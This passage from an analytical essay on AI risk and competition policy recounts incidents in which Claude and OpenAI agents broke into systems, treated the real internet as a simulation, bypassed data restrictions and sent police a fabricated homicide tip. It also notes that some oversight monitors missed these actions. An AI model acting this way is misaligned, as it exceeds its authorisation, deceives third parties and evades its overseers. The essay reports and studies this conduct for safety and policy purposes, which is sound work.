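The break-in was only partly autonomous, judged by whether the harm would continue if people stopped cooperating. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that hosted the message board, the agents soon made a new board. But they were running in tests that OpenAI had decided to resume and was able to stop.

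In less than six weeks, Anthropic changed its explanation of three intrusions by Claude models. In July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models kept describing what they found there as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should have relied less on what they said they believed.

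To find this out, Anthropic restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until they became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original instructions hadn't specified which systems the models could target. The experiment therefore suggests that the fault lay more with the model for Mythos 5 and more with the instructions for Opus 4.7.

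Dividing the fault between the model and its isolation into percentages makes little sense, because changing either can prevent the same harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Replacing the model would therefore have prevented roughly five eighths of the harmful runs. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all of the real incidents, so the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. Isolation also depends on the model, because a model may get out, as OpenAI's agents did.

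Internet access makes such behaviour possible but not inevitable. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, and the model went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

Milder cases can be just as hard to attribute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw, bypassed data restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The form, sent to a police department, reported an invented sighting connected with an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in,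 entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. That gap helps explain why the model sent the form, but not why it made up a sighting.

Competition may have affected how much testing and monitoring these companies paid for, but their accounts of the lapses don't show that it caused them. The incidents are stronger evidence that models and organisations can fail together than that competition causes them to.

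### How each risk feeds the other

The failure-mode analysis divides AI risk by cause. Harm is AI-driven when an AI's own actions contribute substantially to it, AI-enabled when AI helps someone who intends harm, and sociotechnical when it arises from how people, institutions and AI interact. These categories overlap, and competition often contributes to all three, for example when it leads to shorter tests or more access for AI.

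Suppose a company tests each new model for ten weeks and finds 90 percent of the dangerous flaws. If it finds the same proportion of the remaining flaws each week, it will find only about 60 percent in four weeks. If it cuts testing to four weeks to keep up with a rival, it will miss four times as many dangerous flaws, even though its models had no more flaws to begin with. If one of these flaws leads to an AI escaping and causing harm on its own, competition will have made that harm more likely.

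People who disagree about AI often treat such causes as alternatives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, counts eight speakers who locate the danger in human misuse because they see AI as a tool with no will of its own. The more basic disagreement is about whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous AI or adds to it. In the testing example it adds to it, because a human decision determines how many dangerous flaws remain when the AI starts to act.

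The Sienickis also describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap is only conceptual shorthand, because neither side has an agreed unit of measurement. It can widen because AI becomes more capable or because people's capacity shrinks. When an industry loses its reviewers or a regulator loses its experts, an autonomous AI of any given ability becomes more dangerous.

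As people do less of the work, a coupled system also comes to resemble an autonomous one. A rough measure of this is how long the system would keep running if everyone involved quit. An AI that only drafts decisions on insurance claims would be useless the same day. If it could also pay the claims, it might carry on until someone cut off its bank account or electricity. Critch's production web could continue indefinitely once it was self-sufficient. People can no longer protect themselves from a self-sufficient system by withdrawing from it, whether it began as a business or as an escaped program.

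Measures against autonomous AI can also reduce the human share of oversight. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This may be sensible when agents can break into another company within days, but automated overseers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour.

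### Has anyone estimated the two risks separately?

Well-known estimates often combine the two risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), covers both failures of the model and failures of people, organisations and states.

A survey from 2020 came closer to separating them. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 replied. The answers measure only how likely the scenarios are relative to one another. Giving 40 percent to gradual scenarios implies a 4 percent risk from them if the total risk is 10 percent, but 0.4 percent if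 the total is 1 percent.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that in earlier surveys, people who found the subject silly may not have replied, and the same could be true of the 60 researchers who didn't answer this one. Those who did answer were judging AI as it looked two years before ChatGPT.

Davidson makes a more direct comparison, guessing that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess covers only cases in which even the owners of capital lose out, and the figure would be higher if extreme concentration of power also counted as a loss of human influence.

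There is direct evidence for the early stages of both risks. AI agents have acted against their operators' wishes for days, and selection in a simulated market has made agents less accurate without anyone intending it. Nobody has observed drift that people could never reverse, or an AI that could overcome a determined effort to shut it down. The claim that either could happen rests on argument, as does the reassuring claim that people will remain able to withdraw their support and will do so in time.

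The risk from autonomous AI is uncertain, even though researchers have studied it longer than the risk from coupled systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Ranking the two risks therefore depends largely on a guess about how long AI will need people. If AI can soon run its own power plants and chip factories, autonomous AI is the greater danger. If AI depends on people for decades, they will have more time to stop a hostile AI, but they will also have more time to drift.

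## What could change the direction of selection?

To make good use of that time, people would have to change what competition favours. They can change what is profitable, what customers and regulators can see, who has to follow the rules, or how much influence people keep. No remedy will last if the firms that adopt it lose their customers to firms that don't.

### Fines, taxes and public contracts

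In the insurance example, firms that review no claims grow five points faster each year than firms that review them all. Suppose this whole advantage comes from the $30 per customer that the hasty AI saves each year. A fine or tax that takes away that $30 would cancel the advantage. With 2 wrongful refusals for every 100 customers, the fine would have to be $1,500 per wrongful refusal if the regulator found every one, and $15,000 if it found one in ten.

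Smaller fines only slow the drift. If the fines are half as high, a gap of 2.5 points remains, and the reviewed share falls from 50 to 38 percent in twenty years, instead of to 28 percent.

Liability works like a fine when a wronged customer sues. But she has to find out first, and customers who find out already punish the insurer by leaving. Liability therefore adds least when customers are unlikely to find out, which is also when the market punishes the insurer least. A regulator who checks a random sample of refusals doesn't rely on customers to notice.

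Insurers could also stop competing on the cost of review. If they all pay the same levy per customer to fund a joint review office, an insurer saves nothing by sending it no claims. Insurers that skip review would still pay out faster, unless the office reviews only refusals, so that accepted claims don't have to wait for it.

Governments can also influence selection through their own spending. If public bodies pay 15 percent of all premiums and buy only from insurers that review refusals, those insurers keep at least that much of the market, however cheap their rivals become. In Lo and Zhao's model, everyday rewards like this favour aligned AI even when disasters are rare. But an insurer could review refusals for its public customers and use the hasty AI for everyone else.

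### Evaluations, audits and incident reports

Fines and rewards depend on measurement, which gives evaluators some influence over where firms invest. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model how AI developers divide their spending among capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many comparisons with rival models as possible. Evaluators decide how much each capability counts. If they double a capability's weight, a given gain in win rate on it is worth twice as much to a developer.

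Raman and colleagues also analysed LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. New models improved most in the categories where their developer had been furthest behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model gained 4.8 points more. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, although some developers had lasting strengths and weaknesses.

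If developers respond to leaderboards, adding a category for admitting uncertainty could lead those who score badly in it to invest more in improving. But the data don't show that leaderboards cause developers to invest in their weak areas, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may fix weaknesses for their customers' sake. None of the eight categories in the analysis measures honesty or safety, and votes reflect what people like. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader has also grown 2.4-fold, so a developer that gives up some performance for safety may now fall behind more rivals.

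A regulator could rank insurers by how they handle test claims for which it already knows the right decision, submitted among real ones. It would have to keep changing the test claims, or insurers would learn to recognise them. Ranking insurers by the number of complaints would reward those that discourage complaints, for example with long forms.

Even a good test of one AI can miss what happens when others respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and tables end up empty in restaurants that are officially full. Each system does its own task perfectly, so only a test in which the other systems adapt would reveal the problem.

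Competition selects against voluntary incident reporting. An insurer that looks for its own mistakes and publishes them appears worse than one that never looks. Laws can remove this disadvantage by requiring everyone to report. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers of the most advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

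### Rules for everyone

Suppose a regulator requires every insurer to have people review at least 30 percent of claims. Insurers that used to review none now bear part of the cost, so their growth advantage falls from 5 to 3.5 points. After twenty years, people review 54 percent of the industry's claims, compared with 28 percent without the rule. In the Price equation, the minimum reduces how much insurers differ in review, whereas a fine makes growth depend less on it. Only a rule that makes all insurers review the same share stops selection on that share completely.

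Insurers would still compete on whatever the rule leaves out. They could meet the minimum by giving each reviewer 400 claims a day, so the rule should also cover how many errors reviewers catch.

A national insurance regulator can apply its rules to foreign firms because they need its permission to sell policies in the country. But an AI company can train a powerful model without permission from regulators in other countries. This is one reason the companies that build the most advanced AI find it hard to slow down.

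### The frontier AI companies in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures a few days later (Willison, 2026). The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The signatories argued that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone.

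Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. Two companies may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But each can take the lead if the other slows down, and would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for companies to slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these. This has a precedent,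 since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call.

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

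The subscribers' worry is reasonable in principle, because an agreement to hold back a product can harm customers just as price-fixing can. But antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to escape a race that none of them wants. A law that makes every company wait would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

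The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

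Because each company hires its own auditor, selection could also act on the auditors. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. A public agency could prevent this by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund.

### How long should a company wait?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one.

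Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of these measures. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

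Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use a model by the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they suggest that the waiting period alone would add much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

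Waiting even a few weeks could seriously handicap a company if its closest rival is only a few weeks behind and doesn't wait. A law could remove this handicap among American companies, but they would still have it against foreign ones. If the wait applies only to much more capable models, companies could also avoid it by releasing small updates. Ten updates that each improve a model by 2 percent together improve it by about 22 percent, possibly without triggering a wait.

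Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives a company a reason to adopt the practice even if no law requires it. But it works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field.

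Lifland considers the proposals helpful but far too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants an immediate pause on AI research while governments negotiate that agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs.

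### Do such rules protect the companies that propose them?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", according to the same December report by Axios. The objection is that established companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers can't.

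This can happen even if the companies' motives are good. A mandatory audit that costs $2 million a year would add $2 per customer for an insurer with a million customers, but $100 per customer for one with 20,000. A small insurer that reviews every claim might close because of a rule meant to encourage review.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by charging for audits in proportion to revenue or by exempting small firms. A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, takes the second approach. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. They would have to limit the share of their computing power used for this research, and wait a set time after a model's last change before using it to automate that research. Each change would restart the wait, so the bill would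 also close the loophole for small updates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

Exemptions may also eventually leave some of the most capable models outside the rule, if smaller developers keep catching up as they did on LM Arena. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold, perhaps against the wishes of firms that had grown while exempt.

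### Keeping people able to judge

Rules for companies don't ensure that people can still tell when an AI is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They call for research on how to protect human influence and estimate how much of it has been lost.

A law could limit each of the insurers' reviewers to 100 claims a day, which would allow nearly five minutes per claim instead of about 70 seconds. It could require reviewers to write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, since people often defer to an AI once they know its answer. It could also require them to work without the AI one day a month to keep up their skills, and bar managers from dismissing them for overturning its decisions.

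An insurer that did all this alone would need four times as many reviewers as its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to the whole industry. Reviewers would then have a strong interest in defending the rule against insurers that lobby to abolish it. They might also defend it after the AI had become so accurate that their work no longer helped anyone.

Lawmakers could therefore let the protection expire once the AI is rarely wrong. It would be safer to have independent experts who do not work with the AI measure how often it is wrong than to rely on its reviewers, who may stop finding errors because they have lost their skill.

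### What to measure

Three measurements would help regulators notice drift early and make Rasmussen's safety boundary visible.

| Indicator | How an insurer could measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that people review | Count reviewed claims and the time spent on each | The share or the time falls, although nobody has checked the AI's accuracy |
| Override rate | Count changed decisions and add test claims with known errors | Reviewers change fewer decisions and also miss more of the known errors |
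| Cost of reversing a delegation | Switch off the AI for a day and count the claims that staff can settle | Staff settle a smaller share each year, or hiring replacements takes longer |

The difficulty of reversal is the least familiar of the three, but it is the most direct test of whether people could still withdraw. In such a drill, the insurer whose ten supervisors oversee 4,000 AI decisions a day would learn, before any emergency, that it could settle only 5 percent of its claims.

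Frontier AI companies publish a few related figures. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80 percent of its internal code, Axios reports. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted part of the assessment.

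These figures show how much the company delegates and how fast its work is changing. They don't show how often its engineers reject Claude's code, or how long the company would need to adjust to working without Claude. Frontier companies don't appear to publish either figure regularly, but embedded evaluators with employee-level access could collect both.
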